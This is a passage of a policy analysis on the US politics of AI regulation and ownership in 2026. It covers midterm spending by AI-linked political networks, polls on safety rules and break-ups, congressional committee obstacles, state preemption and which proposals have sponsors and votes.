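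In October, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jayapal's charter framework offers unions a seat on AI companies' boards. But the policies that address job losses most directly, such as a guaranteed jobs programme, don't require a break-up, and a company split in two could still automate as much work as before.

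Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Public First, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Leading the Future, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backs, spent at least $54 million on candidates who favour light federal rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats.

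AI groups' election spending may matter less than the totals suggest. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that about 74% of the money went to primaries. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a primary there by 35% to 39%, although his allies outspent his opponents by about $15 million to $8.3 million. In a poll for an advocacy group, about three quarters of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said AI companies' money would make them less likely to support a candidate (Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026)).

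The two networks disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both rely on donors with large stakes in it, so neither is likely to pay for a campaign to break up the companies that made those donors rich.

### Safety rules are popular, and opinion on ownership is soft

Surveys find very broad support for safety rules. On ownership, the answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Four surveys cover the two subjects between them:

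- Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 adults on 18–19 June 2026.
- Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) questioned 1,006 adults on 8–11 September 2023.
- NetChoice's *April 2026 Antitrust Survey* (2026), which an internet trade association commissioned, questioned 2,880 likely voters on 3–9 April.
- Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for the Little Tech Association of 1,275 adults on 6–13 July.

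| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Should the most powerful AI systems be "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment"? | 89% support |
| Verasight | Should the government have "authority to block the release of an AI system" that poses a risk? | 81% support |
| Verasight | Should AI companies have to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public"? | 69% support, or 64% when the question named Sanders as the sponsor |
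| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | "Would you support or oppose a proposal to break up the big AI companies?" | 68% support, 32% oppose |
| NetChoice | Would "breaking up America's leading tech companies" help or hurt the United States in the AI race with China? | 38% hurt, 21% help, 16% no impact, 25% unsure |
| NetChoice | Which one or two issues should be policymakers' top priority? | 2% chose "breaking up large tech companies" |
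| Axios | Should state and federal agencies use existing antitrust laws against tech companies? | 68% support, 3% oppose |

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator favours antimonopoly rules and NetChoice opposes them, and each got a poll result that suits its position. Vanderbilt's question came after a short case for each side and had no "unsure" option. NetChoice's question mentioned the race with China and had an "unsure" option, which a quarter of respondents chose. Vanderbilt's figure is also more than three years old.

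The results are compatible if most Americans dislike the companies' power but seldom think about break-ups. The 2% figure supports this, although the same share chose winning the AI race with China. A member of Congress would therefore risk few votes by either supporting or opposing a break-up.

The answers on Sanders's stock proposal suggest that changes in ownership alone don't frighten people. Mentioning his name lowered support by about five points, roughly the margin of error for comparing the two halves of the sample. But the question included no argument against the plan. Half of Anthropic alone would be worth about $550 billion at its offering price, and opponents would surely call the transfer a confiscation. The fund would also own half of every competing AI company, so control might become more concentrated unless the law limited how the fund could vote.

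### China, committees, state laws and the stock market

Trump's main argument against regulation is that it would slow the United States down in a race with China that has "a winner" and "a loser". The argument works better against break-ups than against safety tests, because a test may delay one model by weeks, while a divided company might never again be able to pay for the largest training runs. Voters care less about the race than Trump does. In Verasight's survey, 25% were very concerned about falling behind China, and 46% were very concerned about AI that humans can no longer control.

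Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A special committee on AI could help, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. An ownership law would be even harder to move through committee, since Jayapal's framework covers antitrust, banking, labour and data.

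The Obernolte-Trahan draft included preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It would have overridden, for example, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) reports a December 2025 Morning Consult survey of 1,800 voters, who backed the states' right to regulate AI by two to one. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it displaces only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to this, and without him the bill may not get the support of four Republican senators.

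Supporters of safety rules can also bargain with preemption, because AI companies want one national standard badly enough to accept some regulation in return. Supporters of a break-up have nothing comparable to offer the companies.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026. It provides for internal and outside auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and leaves open later regulation. Opponents of a law can now point out that the companies already accept audits, while supporters can answer that the companies have little reason to object to a law requiring what they have promised. The accord mainly concerns safety, so it doesn't help either side in the debate over ownership.

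**Shares and pensions.** Pension funds and ordinary savers own AI companies through index funds, so a law that lowered share prices would hurt many voters. Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market. In 1935 the utilities tried to mobilise their shareholders against Congress, and AI companies could do the same with far more shareholders. After a deep crash, people who had already lost their savings would have less to protect and more reason to blame the companies.

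### What the states can do alone

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states have kept regulating AI since Trump warned them against it in December 2025. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won full control of six more state governments and the attorney general's office in Texas, Ohio and three other states. State attorneys general can bring antitrust suits in federal court, as many did against Google, but they must meet the same tests that the federal government failed when it requested break-ups.

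A state has little power over the structure of a national company. If it banned super-voting shares in companies incorporated there, founders could reincorporate in another state. It has much more power over land, and can ban new data centres. Such a ban slows the companies that build most, but it also protects those that already own many data centres, because newcomers can no longer build. If several big states followed Ohio, compute might grow more slowly and become harder for a new lab to rent.

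### Which tools have a sponsor, and which have votes

| Tool | Sponsor | Votes in the next Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption for sharing safety information | Senators Banks and Schiff, one from each party | Probably enough, through the defence bill |
| Outside audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns | Members of both parties | Probably enough in the House, but uncertain in the Senate and with the president |
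| Federal charters with structural separation | Jayapal, in outline | Far too few |
| Reversal of recent large mergers | Booker and four other Democratic senators | Far too few |
| Transfer of half of AI companies' shares to a public fund | Sanders | Far too few |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Far too few |
| Cap on each firm's compute | No prominent sponsor | None |
| Equal-access duties for cloud providers | No prominent sponsor | None |
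| Limits on super-voting shares in AI companies | No prominent sponsor | None |
| Antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown | No prominent sponsor | None, and Hawley and the administration oppose it |

The two tools closest to passing would also do the least to limit concentration, and even they might not pass. In September the Senate blocked a Republican senator's bill that would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their systems, one of the mildest rules proposed.

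Equal-access duties seem to be the most neglected option. They would benefit smaller technology firms without breaking up any company, and 76% of the adults in Vanderbilt's 2023 survey agreed that large technology companies should be public utilities with equal access and uniform prices. A sponsor might find more Republican support for these duties than for separation.

Supporters of stronger measures will have new allies in the Senate. Sherrod Brown, whose amendment to cap the size of banks failed in 2010, won his race in Ohio, and Abdul El-Sayed, who campaigned for divestitures by the largest technology companies, won in Michigan. Two senators fall far short of the sixty votes needed to end a filibuster, but they can introduce bills and question executives. If Trump vetoed popular bills, Democrats would have a campaign issue for 2028.

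A law that changes who owns AI companies will probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029, unless a crisis leads about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to support it sooner.
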